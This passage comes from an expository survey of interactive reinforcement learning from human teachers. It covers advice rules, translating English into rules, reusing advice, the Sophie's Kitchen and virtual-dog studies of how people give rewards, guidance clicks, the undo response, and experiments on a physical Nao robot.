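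ModelSize is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and keeping it small favours simple solutions. DataMisfit measures how far the values are from what the learner has experienced, and AdviceMisfit measures how far they violate the rules. C and μ set how much each misfit counts.

Suppose that, in some state, the value of holding is 11 based on experience, but the rule requires 14. Ignoring ModelSize, let C be 1 and μ be 2. A value of 14 misses the data by 3, for a penalty of 3, while a value of 11 misses the rule by 3, for a penalty of 6. The learner therefore chooses 14, following the advice. Maclin and colleagues reduced the weight on the advice as the learner gained experience, multiplying it by e^(−n/2500) after n games. In this example, the weight drops below 1 after a little over 1,700 games, and from then on 11 has the smaller penalty.

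The weak point of this rule is the 10. Someone who knows when to hold a ball probably has no idea what holding is worth on the learner's internal scale. Maclin and colleagues therefore let the teacher state a preference between two actions:

if d ≥ 8, then Q(hold) − Q(pass) ≥ β

Here β is the minimum lead holding should have, and it can be a small positive number. Utgoff and Clouse had derived such inequalities from an expert's choice in one position, and a preference rule extends them to a whole region. The program now has to fit the values of all actions together, because a single constraint can involve two of them.

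The test was BreakAway, in which two attackers try to score against a goalie. The attacker with the ball can shoot, pass or move in one of four directions. Attackers who choose at random score in less than 3% of games. One rule was to shoot within 15 metres of the goal if the goalie was at least 25 degrees off the line to the goal's centre. At 25,000 games, learners with preference rules earned significantly more reward than learners with value rules or no advice, averaged over ten runs.

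The two advised groups received slightly different advice. The value rules covered all six actions and warned against three of the moves. The preference rules ranked shooting above all the alternatives in some states, and passing in others. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from what the teacher recommended rather than the form of the rules. The lead also lasted surprisingly long. By 25,000 games, the weight on the advice had shrunk to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size, so the rules had almost no direct influence left. Their effect must have come through the games they had led the learners to play earlier.

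Torrey and colleagues found a more temporary benefit. In a harder version, with three attackers against a defender and a goalie, they gave learners one rule about when to shoot. Learners with this advice were more likely to score than those without it until about game 1,750. After that, both groups scored in around half of their games.

### From an English sentence to a rule

The teachers in these experiments supplied their rules in formal notation. Most people would rather say "hold the ball when nobody is near you", and Kuhlmann and colleagues had begun work on a translator. They took 500 statements in CLang, the language in which coaches instruct simulated soccer teams, and wrote an English version of each. A program called SILT learned from these pairs to replace English phrases with pieces of CLang.

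SILT translates the smallest phrases first and then combines them. In "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it turns "player 2 has the ball" into a condition, then "pass to player 10" into an action. It then attaches the action to player 2 and joins the condition and the instruction into a rule. On sentences it had not seen, SILT produced completely correct translations about a third of the time and mostly correct ones for most of the rest. A mostly correct translation can still be dangerous, because losing only the "not" from "do not pass to the goalie" reverses the advice.

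Large language models have made this step much easier. A current model can write a formal rule from an English sentence without first training on hundreds of matched pairs for that task. It can also turn the sentence into a reward function, or give action advice by reading the state at each step and naming an action. Rules and reward functions affect the learner differently. If "don't pass when nobody is near you" becomes a rule, it can lower the value of passing in that situation before the keeper has tried it. If it becomes a penalty in the reward function, the keeper has to make some of those passes before it learns to avoid them.

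Even a better translation can't supply details the speaker left out. "Near" might mean 8 metres or 3, and a language model has to choose a number, which may be wrong even if the rule reads well. Spoken advice can also be misheard. A program can reduce both risks by showing the teacher the finished rule, including its numbers, before the learner uses it.

### Reusing advice in similar states

The learner can also work out where a piece of advice applies, so the teacher doesn't have to state a condition. In persistent advising, the teacher names an action in one state, as Clouse and Utgoff's teacher did, and the learner stores the advice. In the simplest form, the learner may repeat the stored action when it returns to exactly the same state and the teacher gives no advice. The probability of repeating it starts at 80% and declines, so the learner gradually relies more on its own policy.

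Exact matches are rare when states are continuous, so broad-persistent advising sorts states into clusters and applies advice to the whole cluster. Liang and Cruz argue in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) that the clusters can be too coarse. In an earlier experiment with a domestic robot, the standard procedure sorted all the robot's 64-by-64-pixel camera images into just four clusters, so advice about one image could apply to another that needed quite different advice.

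Their alternative, Encoder BPA, compares situations by what a teacher would do in them. Before the learner starts, a neural network called the encoder is trained on a teacher's behaviour. It compresses the last 16 states into a short list of numbers from which it can predict the teacher's action, so situations that call for similar actions get similar lists. During learning, the program stores each piece of advice with the current list. When the teacher gives no advice, it looks up the five most similar entries above a set similarity threshold. It takes a majority vote of their actions if these are discrete and an average if they are continuous, but discards the result if the actions differ too much.

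Liang and Cruz tested this on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the learner balances a pole, using discrete pushes in Cart-Pole and continuous ones in Inverted Pendulum. In the other two, it controls a four-legged robot, the "ant", once with full information and once without two of its velocity readings. The teacher was a trained network that advised on half of all steps, and in the main experiments its advice was always reliable (an accuracy of 1.0). They used two kinds of network, LSTM and Mamba, as the encoder. The table shows how often each method reused advice, on average.

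| Method | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant, velocity hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Encoder (LSTM) | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Encoder (Mamba) | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

The first row confirms that exact matching hardly works in these tasks. The other rows show how often the program found something to reuse, whether or not it was suitable. Clustering scored highest on the fully observed ant because it had sorted all the robot's states, each described by 105 numbers, into only two clusters.

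The reward curves are better evidence, and they show that Encoder BPA improved early learning on all four tasks. Later in training, the stored advice could hinder learning. In Inverted Pendulum, averaging old pushes sometimes produced an unsuitable one, and rewards fell. In the ant task, a looser similarity threshold let the learner reuse advice more often and progress faster at first, but ultimately kept it from converging. Liang and Cruz suggest making the stored advice fade faster, much as Maclin and colleagues faded their rules.

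The encoder had also learned from the teacher's own actions before the comparison began, and Liang and Cruz acknowledge that this extra supervision may explain some of the improvement. A human teacher would have to perform the task many times to provide it, which reduces the effort that reuse is supposed to save. Few people could advise on half of all steps, either.

Liang and Cruz also lowered the advisor's accuracy to 0.9 on the ant task. Encoder BPA was sensitive to the errors, as were the other methods. The encoder finds similar situations but does not check whether the advice stored with them is correct, so one wrong action from the teacher can be reused many times.

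## What do people mean when they reward or punish a learning agent?

A teacher who says "left" or writes a rule tells the learner what to do, but one who presses a "good" button sends only a number, and the designer has to decide what it means. Many early systems treated it as part of the task's reward, which assumes that people score what the learner has just done and always give the same behaviour the same score. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal questioned this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), where they had people train a simulated robot and recorded every reward.

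### Sophie's Kitchen

The robot, Sophie, has to learn to bake a cake in a video game. It stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and it can hold only one object at a time. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

To succeed, Sophie must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, lists one correct sequence of 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, lead to a disaster state, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the attempt. Every other non-goal state gives a reward of −0.04, to encourage short solutions.

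Sophie learns by Q-learning with a learning rate α of 0.3 and a discount factor γ of 0.75. At the first of the 28 actions, a reward for the finished cake is discounted to about 0.0004 of its size, so rewards along the way matter a great deal.

The player gives rewards by dragging the mouse. Dragging up draws a green bar for a positive reward, and dragging down draws a red bar for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sophie keeps acting without waiting for a reward. Starting the drag on an object marks the reward as being about that object. The learning algorithm does not use this mark, which the researchers included only to see what people were trying to communicate.

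Eighteen people played. They were informed that they could not tell Sophie what to do and could only send feedback. They trained for as long as they liked and received $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. All but one taught Sophie the task.

### Rewards for what comes next

An object reward meant as feedback should concern the object Sophie has just used, but for eight of the players, fewer than half of the object rewards did. To find rewards that feedback could not explain, Thomaz and colleagues looked for positive rewards given to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. The game starts with these objects empty on the shelf, so the rewards could not be for something Sophie had achieved. Fifteen of the 18 players gave at least one such reward. The researchers concluded that these players meant "pick this up next", and called the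 rewards anticipatory.

Q-learning cannot read a reward this way. Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, all action values are 0, and the player sends +1 on the bowl. Leaving out the small step penalty, the update is

Q(s, put down spoon) ← 0 + 0.3 × [1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0] = 0.3

Sophie is now more likely to put the spoon down in that state and no more likely to take the bowl. Later updates will also raise the value of picking up the spoon, because that leads to a state where putting it down brings a reward.

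The test case is ambiguous. In the thesis's own 28-action solution, Sophie turns back to the shelf four times while the empty tray is still there, so a player who rewards the tray then may be giving ordinary feedback, meaning "good, you came back for it". The figure of 15 also counts every player who did this even once, though Thomaz and colleagues report that well over half of the players gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards this way. On the other measure, an object reward that is not for the last object used could be for an earlier one, or for nothing in particular. Some players said in interviews that they never understood what object rewards meant to Sophie.

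The interviews are better evidence of intent, because many other players said that they had used object rewards to point out what Sophie should or shouldn't use next. But the game had forbidden them to give instructions and then given them a way to point at things. The study shows that people will turn a reward into a hint under those conditions. It doesn't show how often they would do so with a plain "good" button. (Thomaz and Breazeal later gave players a separate channel for guidance.)

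People also react to what a learner seems about to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the example of a child or dog being scolded before it has done anything wrong, and proposes a learning algorithm that accepts feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. A robot could then learn to avoid a catastrophe from feedback on its intention, without having to experience the catastrophe. Disapproval would warn the cliff walker before it fell, provided that it showed where it was going early enough for someone to object.

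Reactions that people don't send deliberately are even harder to attribute to a particular cause. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a study of people's reactions while they played a game alongside an agent. The reactions predicted fairly well which behaviours people preferred in the agent, but some of the strongest reactions were to the players' own moves. One player looked confused and upset about their own move, which a program could easily have classified as disapproval of the agent.

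### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards to Sophie were positive. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so praise for Sophie's improvement alone doesn't explain the imbalance.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a pupil, and several players said they expected positive feedback to work better. Alternatively, players may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. A Q-learner that receives −1 changes a number in a table and goes on to its next action, so it can seem to be ignoring the teacher.

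Thomaz and Breazeal followed up both ideas in *Teachable robots* (2008). According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), one version of the game let players give the robot itself a reward, separate from rewards about the kitchen, and the numbers of positive and negative rewards evened out. This fits the first explanation, since players could then encourage Sophie without praising a particular action.

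To address the second explanation, they made Sophie respond to disapproval. Thomaz argues in the thesis that praise has one clear meaning, while a negative reward can mean both "that was wrong" and "now put it right". In the modified game, a reward below −0.25 still lowered the action's value, but Sophie also reversed the action if possible, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. Sophie could not undo using one object on another. Ninety-seven people played one of the two versions online.

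| Average per player | Standard Q-learning | With undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first success | 208.9 | 164.9 |
| Actions in all | 255.7 | 224.2 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 |

The difference in total actions could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. Failed attempts fell by 37%, which would matter for a robot that failures could damage. Backing up was a useful response to disapproval in a kitchen where most actions are reversible. This does not establish that the players meant "undo", because backing up may help a learner whatever the teacher had in mind.

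The preference for praise may also depend on whether people can stay silent. In an experiment described below, Ho and colleagues required people to respond to every possible move of a virtual dog, right or wrong. The average response was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is almost neutral. Sophie's players, by contrast, could let a bad action pass without comment, so an algorithm that treats their silence as neutral may miss some of their disapproval.

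### Teachers adjust to the learner

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected players to tire of giving feedback. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session. In interviews, players said they gave more rewards once they realized that Sophie was learning from them. Many said she learned in stages, with sudden large improvements. This is a fair description of Q-learning, where the effect of an update often shows only when the learner starts again after a failure. However, the increase in rewards came late, and Q-learning benefits more from early rewards.

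Many players tried object rewards at first but dropped them, saying they did not seem to have any effect. They were right, since the algorithm treated an object reward like any other. But a designer who looked only at the end of training would have seen few object rewards and might have concluded that people had no use for them.

If teachers act on their beliefs about the learner, correcting those beliefs should improve their teaching. *What Do You Think I Think? (2026)* tested this with a learner that estimates what the teacher believes about it and chooses its feedback to the teacher accordingly. People gave this learner more informative lessons and rated its feedback as the most useful, though they weren't necessarily aware that they were teaching it better. Some other measures, including total session length, showed no clear difference, possibly because the task was simple enough that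 people could teach any of the learners adequately.

Whether a teacher praises or blames an action can even depend on what the teacher thinks of the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In its first two attempts, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third attempt, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared people's scores for the first step of that attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50.

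| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

In an ordinary reward function, a given step from a given state has the same reward whatever the dog did earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action instead:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Both values depend on the learner's current policy, so the difference measures how much better the action is than what the learner usually does. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of about 6 − 2 = 4 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −4 for the good one. As a learner adopts an action, the action's advantage shrinks towards 0, which would also explain why trainers often taper off their praise.

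The results support only part of this. The bad dog's score differed reliably from the other two, so an improvement did earn approval. But the alright dog was only doing what it always did, and it should have scored about 0. It received the lowest average of all, though the difference from the good dog was not statistically significant. People seem to have judged the step partly against the dog's past and partly against the goal they had been given. (The algorithm COACH takes the advantage reading as its starting point.)

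People's standards also seem to shift in recordings of them training more complex agents. *Pref-GUIDE (2025)* compared stretches of behaviour that were similar according to an image-recognition network, and found that people scored them inconsistently in tasks requiring longer horizons and more exploration. The paper attributes this to people rewarding effort early in training and expecting results later. This comparison can't distinguish a changing standard from careless scoring, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment can, because its three groups scored the same step and differed only in what they had seen before.

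### A message or an incentive?

A child who gets a sticker for using the toilet might conclude that this is a way to get stickers, or that it was the right thing to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) devised a task in which these two interpretations lead to different behaviour. A dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top right by following a path up the left side and along the top. The other four squares are a garden that the dog must stay out of.

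Suppose the teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. A dog that treats these as messages learns the path. A dog that wants to collect rewards can go up, up and right, cut down through the garden for two moves, and step left onto the starting square. The last move earns +1 for leaving the garden, so the round trip earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the dog can repeat it forever. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. With γ = 0.9, looping forever is worth about 4.09, while going straight to the house is worth 3.44. The loop is worth more only if the dog gives enough weight to future rewards. With Sophie's γ of 0.75, the loop is worth 2.20 and the direct route 2.73.

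In their first experiment, 39 people each scored all 24 single moves a dog could make on the grid. The scale ran from an electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. On average, the six-move loop earned +1.20. Ho, Cushman and colleagues published a fuller analysis in 2019, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They found that 36 of the 39 people had created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog could exploit, based on each person's own judgement of what dogs like. For example, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

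Praise and scolding are already forms of communication, so the scale might have biased the result. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half used only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and half used only words. Exploitable loops appeared for 36 of the 40 people who used physical feedback and 35 of the 40 who used words.

A teacher might still remove the loops when working with one dog over time. In another experiment, a pre-programmed dog gradually mastered the path and then walked the six-move loop. After two perfect days, the loop still earned +0.67 on average. In a longer version, the average after seven perfect days was +0.19, not reliably different from 0. People were evidently weaning the dog off rewards, though they kept rewarding the intermediate steps. The reward rate rose in Sophie's Kitchen, but those figures come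 from a period when Sophie still had much to learn, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

In the most demanding test, the dogs learned from the feedback people gave them. Ho and colleagues assigned 180 people to six learning algorithms, four that maximized reward and two that treated each reward as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. People taught both of the evidence-based learners to reach the house. They also taught the reward-maximizers to stay on the path, but those learners wandered along it collecting rewards and did not reliably enter the house. Their teachers watched this happen over ten game days and gave them just as much reward for the intermediate steps. In simulations, all six learners mastered the task when the teacher rewarded only entering the house and punished going backwards or into the garden. The pattern with human teachers held when the learners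 stopped making random moves, and again when the game showed a child instead of a dog.

People may instead intend rewards as incentives but be bad at designing them. It is much easier to judge that a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises than to spot a six-move loop, and ten short game days give a teacher little time to find a better scheme. The experiments can't fully distinguish poorly designed incentives from rewards meant as messages. The difference hardly matters to someone building a learner, because in either case maximizing the teacher's rewards produces behaviour the teacher doesn't want.

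The two readings lead to different predictions about what happens after the teacher leaves. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student would stop writing that way when the praise ended if the praise was the only motive, but would continue if they had taken it as information about good writing. Designers want a robot to continue in the same way after its trainer leaves.

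Recent reviews accept that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes this insight as the central theoretical contribution of this line of work. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems (2026)* adds that feedback may concern a particular action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that a learner should distinguish between them.

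Even the 39 people in the first experiment had two common ways of giving feedback, and only one of them fits the reading "that was the right action." Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, although all but five of them had mentioned the house when asked what they were teaching. Ho and colleagues suggest that these 16 may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later. For a reward-maximizing dog with such a teacher, pacing back and forth is worthwhile even at Sophie's γ of 0.75. A dog that reads each reward as approval of its action wrongly learns that walking away from the house is correct.

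## Does letting people guide the next action improve learning?

Many of Sophie's players tried to use a reward to point at the object they wanted Sophie to pick up next, but the program credited that reward to Sophie's previous action. Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a second signal for guiding the next action. The left mouse button still sends rewards, and the right button draws a yellow square around an object, which the instructions describe as a way to tell Sophie "Pay attention to this!"

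### A click before the action

The modified program repeats five steps:

1. Sophie waits 1.5 seconds. If the player clicks on an object during that time, the program stores it.
2. If there was a click, Sophie chooses at random among the available actions that involve the object. If not, it chooses as before, from the actions with the highest or nearly highest values.
3. Sophie carries out the action.
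4. A short delay gives the player time to send a reward.
5. The program updates the value of the action with the usual Q-learning rule.

Suppose an untrained Sophie faces the full shelf with empty hands. It has seven possible actions: picking up one of the five objects, turning left, or turning right. If the player clicks on the bowl, the only action left is picking it up, so Sophie does that for certain instead of one time in seven. If the player then sends +1, the value of picking up the bowl rises from 0 to 0.3, ignoring the small step penalty.

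The guidance click doesn't change any stored value. If the player guides Sophie to the bowl but forgets the reward, the update uses only the step penalty of −0.04, and the value of picking up the bowl falls to 0.3 × (−0.04) = −0.012, slightly below the value of actions Sophie has never tried. Guidance gets Sophie to take the right action, but early in training it takes a reward to make Sophie repeat it.

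In principle, guidance narrows the learner's choice of actions without determining it. In Sophie's Kitchen, it is often closer to action advice. Sophie can hold only one object at a time, so a click on something on the shelf or table usually leaves her one option, either to pick it up or to use the object in her hand on it. But players can click only on objects, so they cannot click on the oven or the table, or tell Sophie to turn, which involves no object.

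### One expert and 28 ordinary players

Thomaz tested the method in two ways. In one test, meant to show how much guidance could help at best, a single expert trained ten Sophies with rewards alone and ten with rewards and guidance. The expert gave both groups one reward after every action, and also clicked on the right object at every opportunity for the guided group. This test used a shortened recipe that left out the stirring, among other things.

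The other test used ordinary people and the full recipe. Eleven players had both signals, and 17 had only rewards.

| Average per training session | Expert, rewards only | Expert, with guidance | Players, rewards only | Players, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11 |
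| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

For the expert, guidance cut attempts by 30%, actions by 39% and failures by 48%. For the ordinary players, it cut attempts by 49%, actions by 55% and failures by 38%. Their Sophies also wandered less. They spent 72.4% of their time in states that lie on a fairly direct route to the finished cake, compared with 60.3% without guidance. (A route counts as fairly direct if it has no loops and is at most a quarter longer than the shortest one.)

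These differences are large, and guidance probably explains some of them, but how much is less certain. The expert was Thomaz, who had designed the method. Because one person did all twenty runs, they show how much results vary with Sophie's random choices but not how much they vary between teachers.

The comparison between ordinary players has other problems. Thomaz recruited additional people for the guidance group and does not report assigning players at random. The comparison group had seventeen players, the same number that succeeded in the first study, so it may consist of those players. If so, they could also give object rewards, and may have spent effort on a signal that had no special effect.

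Some of the improvement may have come from Sophie's 1.5-second pause before each action. In the original game, Sophie kept acting without waiting for the player. The pause gives the player more time to think and makes a late reward less likely to be applied to the wrong action. Neither test included a version of Sophie that paused but ignored clicks, so the effect of the pause can't be separated from the effect of the guidance.

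### Fewer failures, but not safer actions

Thomaz points out that having fewer failures is especially valuable for a robot that might not survive many of them. The total number of failures depends on both how often the learner fails and how long it trains. Dividing the published average number of failures by the average length of training gives the failure rate. The rates below are ratios of group averages, which can differ from the average of each player's own ratio.

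| Calculated from the published averages | Rewards only | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Players: share of attempts that failed | 66% | 81% |
| Players: failures per 100 actions | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Expert: share of attempts that failed | 69% | 51% |
| Expert: failures per 100 actions | 2.9 | 2.5 |

When ordinary players trained Sophie, it failed in a larger share of its attempts and more often per action with guidance than without it. Total failures fell only because training was much shorter.

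Almost all the failures in both groups came before the first success, and the unguided players kept training for longer after it. On average, they had 9.6 attempts that did not end in failure, compared with 2.8 for the guided players. These extra attempts added many safe actions to the unguided group's total and so lowered its failure rate. The guided group's higher rate therefore does not mean that guidance made Sophie act less safely.

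If every success after the first took 28 actions, the length of the correct sequence in the thesis, the unguided players used about 240 actions on those later successes and the guided players about 50. Excluding those actions gives rough rates up to the first success of 3.3 failures per 100 actions without guidance and 3.5 with it. Sophie apparently made disastrous moves about as often with guidance as without, but needed fewer moves to learn the recipe.

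The expert's two conditions are easier to compare because about two attempts per session ended without failure in both. Guidance lowered the failure rate per action by only about 14%, while the number of actions fell by 39%. Most of the reduction in failures therefore came from shorter training, even though the expert clicked at every opportunity.

Part of the explanation may be that players can't tell Sophie to turn by clicking. Suppose Sophie is facing the empty oven with the eggs in its hands. It can turn left, turn right or put the eggs in the oven, which ruins the cake. If it has no experience of this state, it has a one-in-three chance of ruining the cake, whether or not the player has a guidance button. A robot's designer could fix this by letting the teacher veto an action or name a safe one.

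### Taking back the last action

The undo response handles this case better. After clear disapproval, Sophie reverses its last action if it can. An ordinary Q-learning update has no visible effect until the learner returns to the same state, which can take a long time. Thomaz and Breazeal argue that a learner should react at once when the feedback comes from a well-meaning person.

The player can disapprove as soon as Sophie turns towards the oven with the eggs, and Sophie then turns back. The feedback comes after the turn but before the harmful action of putting the eggs in the oven.

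The undo response cut failures by 37% in the online test with 97 players. Failures also fell from 2.7 to 1.9 per 100 actions, so shorter training was not the only reason for the drop. Up to the first success, the rate fell from 3.1 to 2.3, a comparison that extra practice after the first success cannot distort. This test assigned players to the two versions at random, so it provides better evidence of a safety benefit than the guidance test does.

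The online game used a much shorter recipe, with no spoon or bowl, and Sophie only had to put eggs and flour in the tray and the tray in the oven. The size of the undo response's benefit therefore can't be compared with that of guidance. Undoing also depends on the teacher noticing the danger while the action can still be reversed. It would help the cliff walker after a step towards the edge, but not after a step over it.

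### Showing the teacher what the learner is considering

Guidance is most useful when no action has a clearly higher value than the others, but a player watching Sophie could not tell when that was. Thomaz therefore changed the program so that, before acting, Sophie looks for one second at the object involved in each action whose value is close to the highest. The player sees one glance if Sophie has settled on an action and several if it is undecided.

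About fifty online players trained Sophie with guidance, some with the glances and some without. Thomaz compared when they gave guidance:

| Share of guidance given when Sophie had | Without glances | With glances |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer actions to choose from | 85% | 79% |
| Three or more actions to choose from | 36% | 48% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because moments with exactly three options count in both rows. Subtracting the overlap shows that the share of guidance given at moments with only one or two options fell from 64% to 52%. Players moved some of their help to moments when Sophie was less certain, although about half still came when she had little to decide.

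The glances also changed how much time players had to give guidance. With three objects to look at, Sophie took about three seconds before acting, and with one object it took one second. In the version without glances, the wait was always the same. Players who saw the glances therefore had more time to click when Sophie was uncertain, and the test can't separate the effect of this extra time from that of the information. The test also measured only when people gave guidance, not whether Sophie learned faster as a result.

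Thomaz ran another experiment with Leonardo, an expressive robot with movable ears and more than 20 motors in its face. People taught it the names of three buttons and then had it carry out a task with them. In one version, Leonardo looked at the button the person was pointing to, then looked back at the person once it had registered the name. In the other, it didn't give these cues, so people had to find out what it had understood by asking it or giving it something to do. The task took 105 seconds on average with the cues and 176 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

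Most of that difference came from lessons with at least two errors, which took 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without. In lessons with one error or none, the version without cues was slightly faster, at 82 seconds compared with 90. The cues seem to have helped people catch a misunderstanding before it caused trouble. However, the cues may have affected how many errors occurred, so the groups of lessons Thomaz compared may have differed in other ways. Leonardo was also not learning by trial and error in this task.

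More recent evidence supports the narrower point that people can spot a robot's mistakes sooner if they can see what it is attending to. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) gave a robot screen-based eyes that showed a reflection of the area it was looking at. The 33 participants told the robot to move objects and interrupted it when it did something wrong. They detected wrong actions earlier with the reflections than with plain eyes, although nobody had told them what the eyes were for. The robot did not learn, but a teacher who wants to stop a learner in time also has to detect its mistakes early.

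A robot can also announce its plans aloud. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, the prototype robot, a wheeled humanoid called Nexi, said the name of its next movement while still carrying out the current one. The trainer had two buttons for approving or disapproving of the current movement and two for the next one. Disapproval of a planned movement went into the same training data as disapproval of a completed one. The researchers trained Nexi to face a person and keep its distance, but they had not yet compared training with and without the buttons for planned movements, so they could not say how many bad movements the announcements prevented.

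### Guidance on a physical robot

Sophie was a simulated agent and could start again immediately after ruining a cake. Suay and Chernova (2011) were the first to test the method on a physical robot, in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. A Nao, a small humanoid robot, sat at a table and learned to sort magnetic objects into two cups. It had to photograph each object, pick it up, move it towards the correct cup and drop it in. Each hand could reach only one cup, so the robot sometimes had to put an object down and pick it up with the other hand.

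The teacher watched through a webcam and could click on one of five regions, such as the robot's left shoulder or the area in front of it. Clicking on the left shoulder limited the robot to actions with its left arm. Suay and Chernova made sure every region left at least two actions available, so that the robot could still explore. They also replaced Sophie's way of choosing actions with ε-greedy exploration, because the original method took more than 80 minutes for even the simpler version of the task.

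In that version, the robot classified an object as plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the harder version, it used four visual measurements, none of which was enough alone to separate the two types, and there were 6,480 possible states. The table gives averages over three runs in each condition.

| | 360 states, rewards only | 360 states, with guidance | 6,480 states, rewards only | 6,480 states, with guidance |
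|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 18 min | 14 min | 55 min | 31 min |
| Actions | 134.7 | 82 | 366.7 | 201 |
| States visited | 22 | 11.3 | 68.7 | 42.7 |

Suay and Chernova conclude that guidance helps more as the number of states grows. Guidance reduced time by 22% in the smaller version of the task and 44% in the larger, and reduced actions by 39% and 45%. The reduction in states visited, however, fell from almost half to 38%. Guidance helped on every measure in both versions, but with three runs per condition and only two task sizes, this is weak evidence for a trend.

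One of the researchers, who had practiced a lot, did all the teaching and followed a fixed procedure. The teacher rewarded and guided each of the first 20 actions. After that, the teacher stepped in only when the robot made a mistake, and then rewarded and guided its next five actions. Even so, the teacher guided more than half of the robot's actions in both versions.

Guidance also changed the balance of praise and blame. Rewards in an average run totaled +17 in the simpler version and +58 in the harder one with guidance, compared with −45 and −75 without it, because the unguided robot made more wrong moves. Players had mostly praised Sophie even though they had no effective way to guide it, so the positive bias that Thomaz and colleagues found may not carry over to a teacher following a strict procedure.

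Each of the Nao's actions took almost ten seconds, so needing 166 fewer of them in the harder version saved nearly half an hour, a benefit that would matter less in a simulation. The experiment supports the claim that guidance speeds up learning on real hardware. It doesn't show whether guidance prevents damage, because the worst mistake the robot could make was to put a magnet in the wrong cup.

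### Help that does not fit into a click

When asked how they would help a robot, people suggest much more than pointing. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people six videos of two learning robots, one cleaning a room and one pushing a box of medication across a table. The videos came from early, middle and late in training. The participants could not intervene, but after each video they described how they would help if they could.

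Their answers contained five kinds of signal. Some people would approve or disapprove, some would correct a movement relative to what the robot had just tried ("slowing the arm down", for example), some would demonstrate the task, and some would give the robot information such as a map of the furniture. Others would deliberately hold back so that the robot could practise or show what it had learned. Sophie's program handles this last kind well, though not by design, because Sophie makes its own choice whenever the player does not click, but the program cannot use a map.

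In interactive experiments, people adapt to whatever the learner responds to, as Sophie's players did when they stopped using object rewards. Hilpert and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem, but as a result their participants never had to carry out their suggestions or find out whether they worked. The study shows the range of help that people think of, but not which kinds would speed up learning.

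A correction relative to the robot's last attempt is one of the easier kinds of guidance to incorporate into learning. In *CueLearner* (2025), the teacher gives this relative feedback by picking from a few options for how an action should change. A person steering a robot arm could choose "further left" without knowing the best angle. This gives the learner more information than a "bad" button does and is easier for the teacher than naming the best action.

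*CueLearner* also describes using a teacher's input directly, one state at a time, as inefficient. The alternative is to train a second policy that imitates the teacher and can make suggestions in states where the teacher has given no input. The clicks that guide Sophie don't generalize in this way, so a player who points out the bowl at the start of one attempt may have to do so again in the next, unless the rewards in between have made picking it up Sophie's preferred action.

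## How can approval and disapproval be turned into a policy?

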